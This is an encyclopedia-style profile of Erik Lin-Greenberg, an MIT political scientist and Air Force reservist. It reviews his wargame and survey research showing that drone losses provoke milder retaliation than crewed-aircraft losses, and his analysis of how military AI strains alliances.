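# Erik Lin-Greenberg, from Air Force officer to MIT political scientist

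## Career in the Air Force and in universities

Erik Lin-Greenberg is an American political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force Reserve. He studies how new military technology affects crises between states, and whether it makes war more or less likely. He first studied drones, and later artificial intelligence and commercial satellites. His best-known work argues that drones can help keep a crisis small because nobody is on board, though the usual worry is that a government will strike more readily when it doesn't risk its own people.

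Most of these studies are meant to measure *escalation*, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, as when a government answers the loss of an aircraft by bombing the battery that shot it down. A *drone* is an aircraft with no one on board. A person may fly it from a distance, or software may do part of the flying. Real crises between well-armed states are rare, and no two are alike, so Lin-Greenberg often gathers evidence from methods such as wargames and survey experiments. In a *wargame*, people play the decision-makers in an invented crisis and choose what to do. In a *survey experiment*, the researcher randomly gives respondents different versions of a scenario and compares their answers. For example, the lost aircraft might have a pilot in one version but not in the other.

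### From officer training to the ground station at Beale

Lin-Greenberg grew up mostly in northern New Jersey. He told American University's *Get to Know Them* (2019) that he first wanted to join the military on September 11, 2001, when he walked home from school under low-flying fighter jets. He chose MIT over a service academy and trained in the Reserve Officer Training Corps, which prepares students at civilian universities to become officers. He published an article on China's offensive air power in the *Air and Space Power Journal* in 2007 and earned bachelor's and master's degrees in political science in 2009.

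Active duty began that September with the intelligence officers' course at Goodfellow Air Force Base in Texas. From August 2010 to July 2013, by the dates Lin-Greenberg gives in a CV of September 2025, he was a flight commander in the 13th Intelligence Squadron at Beale Air Force Base in California, in charge of 125 analysts. (A flight, in this sense, is a subdivision of a squadron.)

The 13th runs one of the Air Force's ground stations, where analysts use pictures and signals from aircraft to produce intelligence for commanders. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Beyond Reachback* describes the setting as a large, darkened room with banks of screens, where some people watch video feeds and others talk into headsets or type in chat rooms. According to *13th IS*, an official photo caption (Brown, 2025), the squadron's material comes from the U-2, a piloted spy plane, and from the Global Hawk and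 Predator drones. The squadron therefore handled material from aircraft with and without people on board, and the contrast between the two is central to his later research.

His research question came up there, at the height of the war in Afghanistan, he told Zimmerman in *A new world of warcraft*, a 2020 MIT profile. He recalled 50 to 60 combat air patrols by remotely piloted aircraft, for surveillance and air strikes, at a time when people regarded drones as an easy fix for everything. But nobody in Afghanistan was contesting the airspace, and he began to ask himself what the United States would do once a better-armed opponent brought down a drone.

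Lin-Greenberg had two shorter postings during his years at Beale. From June to December 2011 he worked for US Air Forces Central Command at Al Udeid in Qatar, where he planned where to send intelligence aircraft and personnel across the command's region. He also went to Kandahar in Afghanistan to help set up a new squadron. From January to April 2012 he was deputy director for intelligence support at the Defense Department's Criminal Investigation Task Force at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, which investigates suspected terrorists. Its teams at Guantánamo Bay help military prosecutors with cases, including those of the detainees charged over the September 11 attacks (Leonard 2014, *200th MPCOM Leadership visits DoD Criminal Investigation Task Force*). Lin-Greenberg coordinated intelligence from several agencies for the tribunals.

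### Columbia, the fellowships and the return to MIT

In 2013 he left active duty for a doctorate at Columbia University and moved to the Reserve. He finished his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint: The Effect of Remote Warfighting Technology on Crisis Escalation*, in 2019. In it, he argued that remote warfighting technology can encourage restraint in crises. The dissertation became the basis of his 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*.

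The American Political Science Association gave the dissertation its 2020 Merze Tate Award, a yearly prize for the best dissertation in international relations, law and politics. In its citation, reprinted in Political Science Now's *Erik Lin-Greenberg Receives the 2020 Merze Tate Award*, the committee praised the mix of methods and called the work a model that other scholars could replicate for other technologies. Hanfling, in *Reviving war-game scholarship at MIT*, goes further and credits him with pioneering the use of experimental wargames in research on international security. Hanfling's article comes from Lin-Greenberg's own university, but the outside committee also praised the way he tested the theory.

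Before becoming a professor, Lin-Greenberg held fellowships at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation in 2018–19 and at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs, in 2019–20. At Perry World House he wrote an article on artificial intelligence in alliances. By then American University in Washington had hired him to start in the autumn of 2020, but he instead joined MIT as an assistant professor that July. He held another fellowship at Dartmouth College's Dickey Center in 2022–23, and MIT promoted him to associate professor in 2024.

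His courses at MIT follow his research fairly closely. They include a graduate seminar on the causes of war, another on the politics of emerging military technology, and undergraduate classes on technology and on US national security policy. In the autumn of 2021, students in the national security class had to play US government agencies in a simulation of a National Security Council meeting after a cyberattack on American soil. MIT has given him one award for teaching (2021) and two for advising and supporting graduate students (2023 and 2024).

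### The reserve career

Lin-Greenberg's service as an Air Force reservist took about 40 days a year in 2019, and his military career has advanced alongside his academic one.

| Years | University post | Air Force Reserve assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2018 | Columbia, doctoral student | Analyst for senior Air Force leaders (to 2014); intelligence policy at Air Force headquarters (2014–2016); leader of a six-member team, 64th Intelligence Squadron, Ohio (2016–2018) |
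| 2018–2019 | Stanford, predoctoral fellow | Joint Staff, operations directorate |
| 2019–2020 | Perry World House, postdoctoral fellow | Joint Staff, operations, then strategy and plans from December 2019 |
| 2020–2023 | MIT, assistant professor; Dartmouth fellow in 2022–23 | Joint Staff, strategy and plans, Western Hemisphere |
| January 2024–May 2025 | MIT, associate professor from 2024 | Director of operations, 718th Intelligence Squadron, Virginia |
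| May 2025 onward | MIT, associate professor | Commander, 820th Intelligence Squadron, Nebraska |

The Joint Staff works in the Pentagon for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the most senior US military officer. Lin-Greenberg's first job there dealt with surveillance and reconnaissance and included analysing new capabilities, which is close to his academic subject. His second job dealt with defence policy for the Americas, which is further from it.

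With the 718th, he returned to the kind of work he had done at Beale. Its reservists work alongside active-duty analysts at the sister ground station at Langley, Virginia, according to Air Force Reserve Command's *New intelligence squadron stands up at Langley*. They study material from the U-2 and drones. He ran operations and training for 110 of the reservists.

The 820th, at Offutt Air Force Base near Omaha, produces targeting and geospatial intelligence. It identifies and locates targets, largely from imagery and maps, before anyone strikes them. It serves the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations around the world. The squadron backs up an active-duty unit, the 20th Intelligence Squadron, and fills in at Offutt when that unit's members deploy, according to Harnack's *820th Intelligence Squadron targeting excellence*. At its activation in 2017, the 820th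 had 82 positions, 63 of them for part-time reservists, according to Air Force Reserve Command's *820th IS holds activation ceremony*. Lin-Greenberg puts its present size at 70.

### The MIT Wargaming Lab

Since 2023 he has also directed the Wargaming Lab of MIT's Security Studies Program with Eric Heginbotham, a research scientist there. MIT researchers were already developing political wargames in the late 1950s, and Hanfling traces much of the modern method to one of them, the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield. More recently, two doctoral students, Suzanne Freeman and Benjamin Harris, had started a working group, with Lin-Greenberg as a faculty sponsor from 2020. The group ran yearly games with mid-career officers from the Naval Postgraduate School, including one whose scenario began with a reactor meltdown in Taiwan.

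The Lab runs a large game each year, and the MIT Security Studies Program's *Flagship Games* describes three. In June 2023, thirty experts represented nearly a dozen countries in a two-day game in which the United States used economic tools in a crisis over Taiwan. The 2024 game, run with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, added nuclear weapons to an existing wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The teams ran it 15 times. The 2025 game focused on companies. Thirty participants formed four teams, representing the US government, European governments, the Russian government and private firms, and worked through an invented crisis set in 2030.

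Playing a war game once can't show whether a different weapon or different players would have changed the outcome. In his research, Lin-Greenberg therefore uses experimental war games, running the same game with several groups and changing one fact between them, so that differences in what the groups do can be attributed, with some caution, to that fact. "War games are data-gathering tools," he said in *The scholar-warrior*, a June 2025 MIT News profile, and he described the Lab as a place to bring experiments into a practice that had mostly belonged to militaries. Players still face no real consequences in an invented crisis, and repeating the game does not solve that problem.

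### Where things stood in late 2026

In his CV of September 2025, Lin-Greenberg describes his position as associate professor "without tenure", meaning that the appointment is not yet permanent. *Meet the 2026 tenured professors* (Daniel, 2026), published that September, lists five people who received tenure in MIT's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences in 2026, and Volha Charnysh is the only political scientist among them. Lin-Greenberg was therefore very probably still untenured at the end of 2026. This is little evidence about the quality of his work, since Charnysh had joined the faculty two years before him.

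He also held the Leo Marx Career Development Chair, a named post for younger faculty, from July 2022. His CV lists July 2025 as the end date, but MIT Center for International Studies' *Erik Lin-Greenberg* still gave him the title in August 2026. The CV is the better source here because university web pages become outdated. MIT Political Science's *Erik Lin-Greenberg* still lists him as director of operations of a reserve squadron, a job he left in May 2025.

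Lin-Greenberg still appears to command a reserve squadron, or at least he did in the summer of 2026. The MIT centre's page and the Belfer Center's *Erik Lin-Greenberg* both list him as a squadron commander. The Belfer Center, Harvard's institute for international security and science policy, also lists him as a visiting scholar in its International Security Program and its Project on Managing the Atom, which deals with nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. It gives no dates for this post, but the post is missing from his CV, so it presumably began after September 2025. He has also been an adjunct fellow of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington, since 2020.

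### What each career gives the other

Lin-Greenberg says each job helps him do the other. He told MIT News that Air Force mentors taught him how to give hard feedback and motivate people, and that he uses both skills in advising students. In his military work, he draws on scholarship to explain the strategic environment to junior personnel. He also uses his military experience to test research ideas, asking, "Would my boss's boss care about the questions I'm asking?"

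Access is the more tangible benefit. Senior officers have told him that they are willing to talk because he served, and he told American University that there is a kind of fraternity in which people speak more freely. This is very useful to him because he wants officers as interview subjects and wargame players, and few civilian scholars could recruit the same people.

Lin-Greenberg's service may also affect his research, since he studies drones and holds a commission in the force that flies them. The finding that drones can steady a crisis is surely welcome to an air force that has come to depend on them, and he has spoken openly about it: "There are huge stabilizing effects that these systems could have," he said in the same interview. A scholar in this position could be influenced by it without shading a result. Years among people who treat drones as ordinary equipment may influence which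 questions seem worth asking, and officers who open up to a fellow officer may share his assumptions.

On the other hand, he came out of active duty complaining that the military treats these systems as tools and leaves their wider consequences unexamined, which is hardly the Air Force's own position. The outside research grants on his CV come from private foundations and institutes, and none come from the Defense Department. The largest was $65,750 in 2024 from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Others can also test much of his evidence. A civilian with no stake in the Air Force could run the same wargame with different players, or send the same survey to a new sample, and see whether the results hold. His interviews are harder to check, and his Air Force service helps him most with those.

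## Drones and escalation: the wargames and the book

The usual worry about drones reflects a wider view among scholars of war that the risk of airmen being killed or captured deters some missions, so weapons that remove this risk should make war more likely. In his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) accepted this reasoning but argued that it covers only the decision to send forces, while a crisis also depends on what a government does after losing some of those forces.

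He opened with two Russian losses in the autumn of 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into Turkish airspace. Moscow denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. In November, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet and a pilot died. This time Russia bombed a Turkish supply convoy and Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, moved warships into the Mediterranean and announced sanctions. The contrast is suggestive, but the jet was the second loss in a month, so Moscow may simply have run out of patience.

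Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make confrontations more frequent, because leaders send them where they wouldn't send a crew and rivals shoot at them more readily, but that each confrontation is less likely to escalate. He later used the term *remote-controlled restraint* for the claim that drones limit escalation in ways that crewed aircraft cannot. The claim covers crises short of war in which a drone does a job that a crewed aircraft would otherwise have done. He counts escalation as controlled even if the two sides skirmish, as long as they don't slide into sustained combat.

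The dissertation's evidence for the first part is mixed. In one survey experiment, 1,609 American adults read about a plan to destroy a rival's chemical weapons laboratory. When the mission was likely to succeed, 77% approved of sending drones, 61% of sending crewed aircraft and 53% of sending ground troops. When it was likely to fail, approval fell to 40%, 20% and 16%. The likelihood of success therefore affected approval more than the type of force did. An earlier version asked members of the public whether they would launch the attack themselves and found no extra support for drones, although military officers did favour them. Lin-Greenberg reasoned that ordinary citizens don't launch attacks, so he asked the new sample about approval instead. The change is sensible, but he made it after getting the first result.

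He also had seven teams of players plan a reconnaissance flight along a hostile border, with a choice between a crewed plane and a drone that carried similar sensors. Six sent only the drone. The seventh wanted both, partly because its members thought an enemy would hesitate to fire on a crewed plane. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that this doesn't directly test whether drones lead to more missions, since every team had to fly this one.

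### Seven teams and a lost aircraft

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg tested the second part of the argument. He recruited 28 people with military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or drone operations, and randomly assigned them to seven teams. The games took place at Harvard and at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in the autumn of 2017 (Lin-Greenberg, *Game of Drones*, 2019).

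Each team played a planning cell at a US air operations centre. In the scenario, the United States is helping an invented ally, Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down a US reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls on the Katunian side. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and that all four people on board had died. The teams then had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander while note-takers recorded what they said.

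| What the teams planned or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| Military operation to recover wreckage or remains | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Need to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Desire to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Fear that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Fear of looking weak | 3 | 2 |

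The players who lost a drone joked about it. "Where do you bury the survivors?" one asked. Nobody thought the loss was worth a battle, and one Army officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But they still wanted to respond, and they worried about America's reputation more than Lin-Greenberg had predicted. One team moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another wanted to go to the United Nations, threaten sanctions and have fighter jets escort future drones. An escort puts people back within range of the same missiles, which undoes part of the benefit of using drones.

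The mood was darker on the other teams, where an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Even so, these players looked for limited targets. On one team, a cyber officer wanted to move forces into position first and hold fire, while an Army officer wanted to hit a whole company of missile sites. They settled on having an aircraft strike a single site from friendly airspace.

Lin-Greenberg had expected both calculation about future attacks and anger about the last one to drive retaliation, but the players talked mostly about future attacks. Nobody used words like "vengeance", which he thinks may reflect their training in the law of war. His evidence for anger is therefore largely the players' tone, with jokes on one side and remarks about never leaving the dead behind on the other.

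Seven games are too few for the statistics he would have liked, so he treats them more like case studies. Still, the split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that exactly those three were randomly assigned the crewed aircraft is 1 in 35, or about 3%, because there are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven. The small number of games is more of a problem for other questions, such as how large the effect is and whether different players would behave the same way.

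A harder problem is that the crisis in a wargame is invented. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, explain how political scientists can use wargames to study rare events. They argue that wargames come closer to real decisions than surveys do, because experts debate and face the consequences of their choices. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, admires the article but points out that a method can be more realistic than a survey and still not be realistic enough. Players may also act differently in another invented crisis.

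Another weakness of the drone game, by the article's own standard, is that it was one-sided. Players handed in a plan and never saw Katunia's response, so Lin-Greenberg observed only one step of what he describes as a chain of action and reaction. His reasons for the design are practical. Without an opposing team, the researcher doesn't have to rule on who won each exchange, and those rulings could introduce bias. Fictional countries let officers play without revealing secrets. He also says that wargames show what is plausible and cannot predict how a real crisis will go.

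### The machine or the deaths

The teams that lost a crewed aircraft in the game also lost four lives, so they may have been reacting to the deaths. They might have responded as mildly as the other teams if the crew had parachuted to safety. Lin-Greenberg used a survey experiment to separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of losing a crewed aircraft. Officers read that a rival had shot down either a Global Hawk drone or a piloted U-2 in international airspace. In the U-2 scenarios, the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers then chose one of five responses: nothing, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force or a limited air strike on the missile site.

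The dissertation reports results for 78 officers. After the pilot's death, 17 of 21 chose one of the two military options, compared with 7 of 19 after the loss of the drone. In the most informative case, where the pilot was rescued, 10 of 19 did, only three more than after the loss of the drone. The 2022 article reports the same pattern in a sample of 158 officers, and Lin-Greenberg concludes that officers see drones and crewed aircraft as different in kind, whether or not anyone dies.

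His best support for this comes from a survey of 1,609 American adults. He gave them the same story, with about 200 people reading each version, and scored their answers from 1 (do nothing) to 5 (launch an air strike). When the rival was militarily strong, the average was 3.18 after a rescue and 2.50 after the loss of a drone. When the rival was weak, the averages were 3.27 and 2.64. Those gaps are too large to be due to chance in groups of that size. Deaths affected people's answers, but so did having someone on board, even if they were rescued.

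Some officers disagreed. One Air Force lieutenant colonel thought the type of aircraft should make no difference to policy, since the rival had attacked the United States either way.

Sending a drone may not impress anyone if losing it matters little. Lin-Greenberg told Military Times about another wargame, in which players planned a show of force after a rogue state launched an intercontinental missile. They could send a crewed B-2 bomber or an uncrewed bomber with similar abilities. Some chose the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked to send both, because they thought the crewed bomber would signal resolve and the uncrewed one capability. A government that wants a rival to back down may therefore still have reason to put people at risk.

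### The three mechanisms in *The Remote Revolution*

Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) draws on the games and surveys, as well as archives and the history of US and Israeli drone operations. He gives three reasons why drone operations are less likely to grow into wider conflicts. The book shared an American Political Science Association award for work on conflict processes and won another for foreign policy in June 2026, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's notice, *The Remote Revolution* (2026).

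The first mechanism is better intelligence. States sometimes fight because each misjudges what the other can or will do, and a drone that watches a border for many hours can correct some of those mistakes. It can also help commanders choose narrower targets. This mechanism depends least on the aircraft being uncrewed, since crewed planes collect intelligence too, but drones can stay longer and leaders are more willing to send them.

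The second is that a drone crossing a border is less of an insult to the target's honour than a pilot or a platoon. Lin-Greenberg (2023) provides some support for this in *Evaluating Escalation*, for which he surveyed foreign policy experts in several countries. He used their answers to rank hostile acts from mild to severe on an "escalation ladder", and found that more physically present and more visible acts ranked higher. Drones add rungs to this ladder between doing nothing and sending people. But Lin-Greenberg warns in the dissertation that the target may see an action as more hostile than the sender intended.

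The shootdown game tested the third mechanism, weaker pressure to avenge a lost machine. Rivals can anticipate this weaker pressure, which makes them bolder. In one of the book's surveys, officers were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian Shahed 129 drone than an equally threatening crewed Su-25 jet. In a short review, Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University picks out this result as one of the book's elegant moments.

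### How governments reacted to real losses

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and China brought down dozens of crewed and uncrewed US military aircraft outside combat zones. When they shot down a drone, Washington generally refused to acknowledge it, even after they had paraded the wreckage through their capitals. It could not do that when a crew had been killed or captured. In an extreme case in 1969, the United States mobilised forces on a large scale after North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane and killed 31 Americans. But according to the dissertation, the usual US response to a crewed loss was a strongly worded diplomatic note, so the responses to the two kinds of loss often differed only in whether Washington protested.

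The most famous loss was the U-2 that Gary Powers was flying over the Soviet Union in 1960. The Soviets captured Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. In an interview for MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg made the plausible but untestable claim that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the plane had been a drone, because both governments would have preferred to keep quiet.

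Israel provides a sharper contrast between crewed and uncrewed losses. After losing an F-16 in February 2018, it reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences. It has shown restraint after losing drones, according to Schleusener's summary of the book's cases in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*. The F-16 case fits the survey result about rescued pilots, since Israel responded heavily even though the pilot survived. But Israeli strategy may explain some of the restraint, because the country's official aim between major wars is to keep its fights small and delay the next big one, which would give it a reason to ignore a lost drone in any case.

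The case that fits best came on June 20, 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk. Relations were already bad because President Trump had pulled out of the nuclear deal with Iran, and The World said the incident had many of the ingredients of a wider war. The United States responded with a cyberattack. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. A low price can't explain the response, because the drone cost about $130 million, more than the $115.5 million that Lin-Greenberg gives for an F-35 fighter.

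Trump tweeted the next day that he had stopped air strikes on Iran ten minutes before they were due, because the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. That reasoning is almost the same as Lin-Greenberg's. But none of the four drone teams in his wargames had recommended strikes, whereas the US government came within minutes of launching them. The absence of a crew gives a leader a reason to hold back, but a different president might have gone ahead with the strikes.

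When he spoke to Military Times, Lin-Greenberg had not run the game with foreign officers to see whether America's rivals would also hold back. He had met a retired Chinese officer, roughly equal in rank to a one-star general, who talked about casualties and drones much as American officers do, but one conversation is thin evidence. Russia's silence in October 2015 is better evidence, and so is a case from June 2017, when Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone and Tehran made no public comment. A month earlier, Iran had threatened strikes on Pakistani territory after militants based there attacked its security forces. These cases at least show that the restraint isn't peculiar to Americans, though a government can also stay silent for other reasons. In the 2022 article, Lin-Greenberg calls for games with players from other countries and with civilian officials.

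Lin-Greenberg also cautions that a state's restraint may not last if a rival keeps shooting down its drones, because the losses may become serious. A state with few drones will reach that point sooner.

### More clashes, each of them milder

Lin-Greenberg sums up the effect of drones as "more but milder conflicts". Alnajar's main objection is that he never works out the combined effect of the two changes. The book's evidence covers individual incidents, while its policy advice concerns whole conflicts. Suppose that drones triple the number of confrontations and halve the chance that each one escalates. The number that escalate would then rise by half, even though each confrontation had become safer. Nobody knows the real figures, so showing that conflicts are milder does not settle whether drones make the world more peaceful. Small clashes also do harm even when they do not escalate.

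Alnajar points to a concession in the book that makes this worse. Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "reduce the bargaining range in which rivals can find peaceful negotiated settlements". The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to a fight. If two equally strong states dispute something worth 100, each can expect 50 from fighting, minus its losses in the fight. If each would lose 20, both prefer any deal that gives each side between 30 and 70. If drones cut those losses to 5, both prefer only deals that give each side between 45 and 55. This narrower range could matter more than restraint after a shootdown.

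Lin-Greenberg calls his predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic" and doesn't claim that drones prevent war. He also describes a moral hazard, that leaders who feel safe from the consequences will start more confrontations. His publisher advertises the findings as conclusive proof that drones are far less destabilising than people commonly argue, but the evidence supports only a narrower claim, that a government is less likely to hit back hard after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft in the same circumstances. The evidence for that claim is good, because the games, the surveys and the real cases mostly agree. Alnajar adds that the systematic case studies stop in May 2022 and so leave out most of Russia's drone bombardment of Ukrainian cities. The theory of remote-controlled restraint was never meant to apply to open war, but that campaign is where many people now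 encounter drones.

Schleusener accepts the findings but worries about what they mean for democracies. Voters who don't mourn a lost drone put less pressure on their leaders to retaliate, which helps in a crisis, but they may also pay little attention when their government uses drones to kill. He thinks this weakens democratic control over the use of force, and that Congress should restore some of the lost restraint. He proposes that legal authority for semi-autonomous lethal weapons expire every two years unless Congress renews it. He would also require a named person accountable for every lethal action, a public certification on civilian harm before an agency deploys a new system, and automatic reports whenever US forces attack civilian vessels.

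The public indifference that calms a crisis also frees leaders to act, which is a serious problem for the view that drones are a stabilising technology. In his dissertation, Lin-Greenberg proposed clearer military doctrine, rules of engagement and international agreements on drones as remedies. Those might keep two governments from misreading each other, but they would do little to make voters notice what their own government is doing.

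## Artificial intelligence in alliances and crises

A drone has no crew aboard, but people still decide where it flies and how to respond if someone shoots it down. *Military AI*, software that does military tasks normally requiring human judgement, takes over some of these decisions. It may search surveillance pictures for missile launchers or even choose targets. Lin-Greenberg began studying military AI during his fellowship at Perry World House, starting with its effects on alliances.

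In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Lin-Greenberg argues that AI will make it harder for allies to fight together and to agree on whether to fight. He bases this on research on alliances and on what the technology could do at the time, not on an experiment, and presents his argument as a first step from which others could develop testable hypotheses.

### Sharing the work and the data

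Some allies have far more AI than others. The United States, Britain and Germany scored well in a study of governments' readiness for AI, while Spain, Turkey and Montenegro scored lower. If AI becomes necessary for fighting, allies without it will contribute less, and the others may resent having to do more. NATO had a similar problem in the 1999 Kosovo air war, when many members had few precision-guided munitions or lacked the training to use them, and a few allies ended up running the air campaign.

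Public opposition can keep a country from adopting military AI even if it has the money and engineers to do so. In one survey, 74% of South Koreans, 72% of Germans and 52% of Americans opposed lethal *autonomous weapons*, which can find and attack targets without a person directing each attack. South Korea and Germany each host dozens of US military installations, and Lin-Greenberg suggests that their governments might object if an ally wanted to use such weapons on their territory.

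For AI, *interoperability*, the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together, depends on data. A program learns to recognise missile sites from many pictures of known ones, and then needs a steady supply of new pictures in a format it can read. Allies normally give each other finished intelligence, such as a briefing that leaves out how they got the information. But an AI system may need the raw files, which can reveal the strengths and weaknesses of a country's sensors.

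Governments have reasons to be careful about sharing such material. During the Vietnam War, Washington hesitated to share intelligence with South Vietnam because it feared that communist sympathisers would pass it on. More recently, Turkey may have used intelligence meant for the fight against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria. Sharing is also difficult because the US military keeps its own drone video on several separate networks and in different formats, and contractors treat much of the data from weapons and sensors as their property.

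Pooling data also gives an enemy more places to attack. Researchers have made a program mistake stop signs for speed limit signs by tampering with the examples it learned from, a technique known as *data poisoning*. A rival could use this technique to make a target recognition system overlook missile launchers or label a civilian building as military. The rival would only need to break into the files of the least protected ally to cause the same error for every ally using the shared system.

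Faked orders are another danger. In 2019, criminals cloned an energy executive's voice and got an employee to transfer hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lin-Greenberg thinks a fake command from a senior officer could similarly fool people in a multinational force, who are under pressure and may not know their allies' procedures well.

### From a week to four days

Allies with different interests need time to debate their decisions, and AI may give them less of it. In one US exercise, a space sensor detected a simulated enemy ship, the network automatically sent another sensor for a closer look, and AI picked the best platform to attack it. Lin-Greenberg worries that allied governments could also have less time to decide. If AI warned them that a rival was about to move missile launchers out of their garrisons, the allies would have to agree on a response before the launchers dispersed and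 became hard to find.

NATO has lost deliberation time before. Until 1978, analysts estimated that the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an attack on Western Europe, which gave NATO's leaders a week to choose a response. After the Warsaw Pact expanded its offensive forces, the estimate fell to 14 days, which left NATO's leaders four days to deliberate.

Lin-Greenberg says little about the warning time that AI might add. In the example, NATO's deadline depended both on how soon the enemy could be ready and on how soon NATO noticed, so AI that spotted preparations earlier would give leaders more time to talk. AI shortens that time mainly when a target is about to disappear or when the rival is itself acting faster, and Lin-Greenberg discusses both situations.

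Even with enough time, allies may not all trust the same AI system. Officers can ask a human analyst to justify a conclusion, but the neural networks behind much modern AI reveal little about how they reach theirs. In 2019, the head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command said that he wasn't yet willing to rely on AI to analyse drone video, which was part of the work Lin-Greenberg's analysts had done at Beale.

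Lin-Greenberg expects trust in AI to vary between allies. He cites a 2018 survey in which 13% of respondents in Japan, 17% in South Korea, 25% in the United States and 43% in Turkey said they trusted it. Turkey also had a low readiness score, so the allies who are best at building AI aren't necessarily the ones who trust it most. But the survey polled the general public, so it is weak evidence of how far officers would trust AI when they had to act on its output.

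A rival could also fake a statement by an allied leader, such as a convincing video of a president questioning the value of the alliance or threatening to drag it into a war. Allies already fear being abandoned, and Trump had publicly questioned the value of defending some NATO members, so such a video would add to an existing worry. Even if governments recognised the fake, they would lose time checking what their ally really meant and reassuring their own voters.

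### What allies could do about it

Lin-Greenberg mostly proposes remedies that alliances have used before. He recommends that allies agree in writing on what they will use AI for, starting with easy subjects if necessary. A 2019 agreement between the United States and Singapore, for instance, concentrates on humanitarian assistance and disaster relief. He also recommends that allies adopt common data formats, much as NATO already sets standards for aerial refuelling equipment and thousands of other things, and practise with AI in exercises and wargames.

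His best evidence that governments can share raw intelligence is a 1946 agreement in which Britain and the United States promised to give each other intercepted communications continuously and without request. Few alliances are that close. For larger groups, he points to the computer network that NATO built in Afghanistan to connect the forces of more than three dozen countries, though he grants that linking computers is far easier than building AI that works across an alliance.

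He suggests that allies who still don't want to show each other their data use *secure multiparty computation*, a way of calculating with secret inputs. Suppose three allies hold the numbers 4, 7 and 2 and want only the total. Each splits its number into three random parts (4 might become 10, −9 and 3), keeps one part and gives one to each partner. Each adds up the parts it now holds and announces the result. The three results add up to 13, and no ally has revealed its own number. More elaborate versions could let allies search their combined imagery for targets without showing one another the images.

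This helps with secrecy but may make data poisoning worse, because allies who cannot see a partner's data cannot easily notice that someone has tampered with it. An alliance would need some other way to check the data.

Lin-Greenberg again uses NATO as an example, this time of how allies can respond faster. After 1978, the alliance let senior commanders order more defensive measures without waiting for political approval, improved its communications and held more alert exercises. Later, when planning ballistic missile defences, it considered letting lower-level commanders fire interceptors on their own authority, since a missile would arrive before governments could consult. He thinks commanders facing AI-enabled attacks will need similar authority, with rules agreed in advance.

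He concedes that this may lead junior commanders to use force in ways their governments don't want, and that it gives rivals more opportunities to deceive them. Commanders who don't need orders are harder to fool with fake ones, but easier to fool with fake intelligence because no superior has to approve their decisions. His precedents are also easier cases than the ones that worry him. Shooting at an incoming missile is plainly defensive, whereas striking a launcher because AI reports that it is leaving its garrison could start the war.

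In June 2020, he wrote a shorter essay on new technology in multinational operations. The introduction to Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable: Artificial Intelligence and International Security* cites him on data sharing, in a discussion of risks common to many uses of AI.

### Killer robots in the classroom

*Wrestling with Killer Robots* (Lin-Greenberg, 2021) is a teaching case on the benefits and challenges of AI for national security. It belongs to an MIT series of short, peer-reviewed cases on the ethics of computing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Autonomous Systems and Robotics* (2026) describes the series as suitable for undergraduates in a range of fields.

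He had already weighed the benefits and risks in the 2020 article. AI can go through huge amounts of imagery faster than people, often more accurately and with far fewer staff. Autonomous weapons also keep a country's own troops out of danger. But he points out that protecting troops this way lowers the political barriers to launching an operation, which is the moral hazard he describes with drones. A system working from poisoned data could also kill civilians.

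In the article, Lin-Greenberg takes no side on whether states should ban autonomous weapons. He mentions that Pakistan and Jordan, among others, have called for a ban, and treats such calls as a political fact that alliances must plan around. He also thinks killer robots get too much attention, since armed forces use AI far more often for mundane jobs such as sorting pictures. In February 2022, he told students at the US Army War College that he didn't want to discourage the use of new technologies, only to make leaders mindful of their good and bad effects, according to the college's *MIT expert talks with USAWC students about tactical and strategic implications* (2022).

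### Whom would an expert believe?

The alliance article ended with questions for future research, including whether people who make national security decisions trust AI more or less than other sources. Lin-Greenberg later tested this with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who now directs Perry World House. Horowitz ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office from 2022 to 2024, according to Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026).

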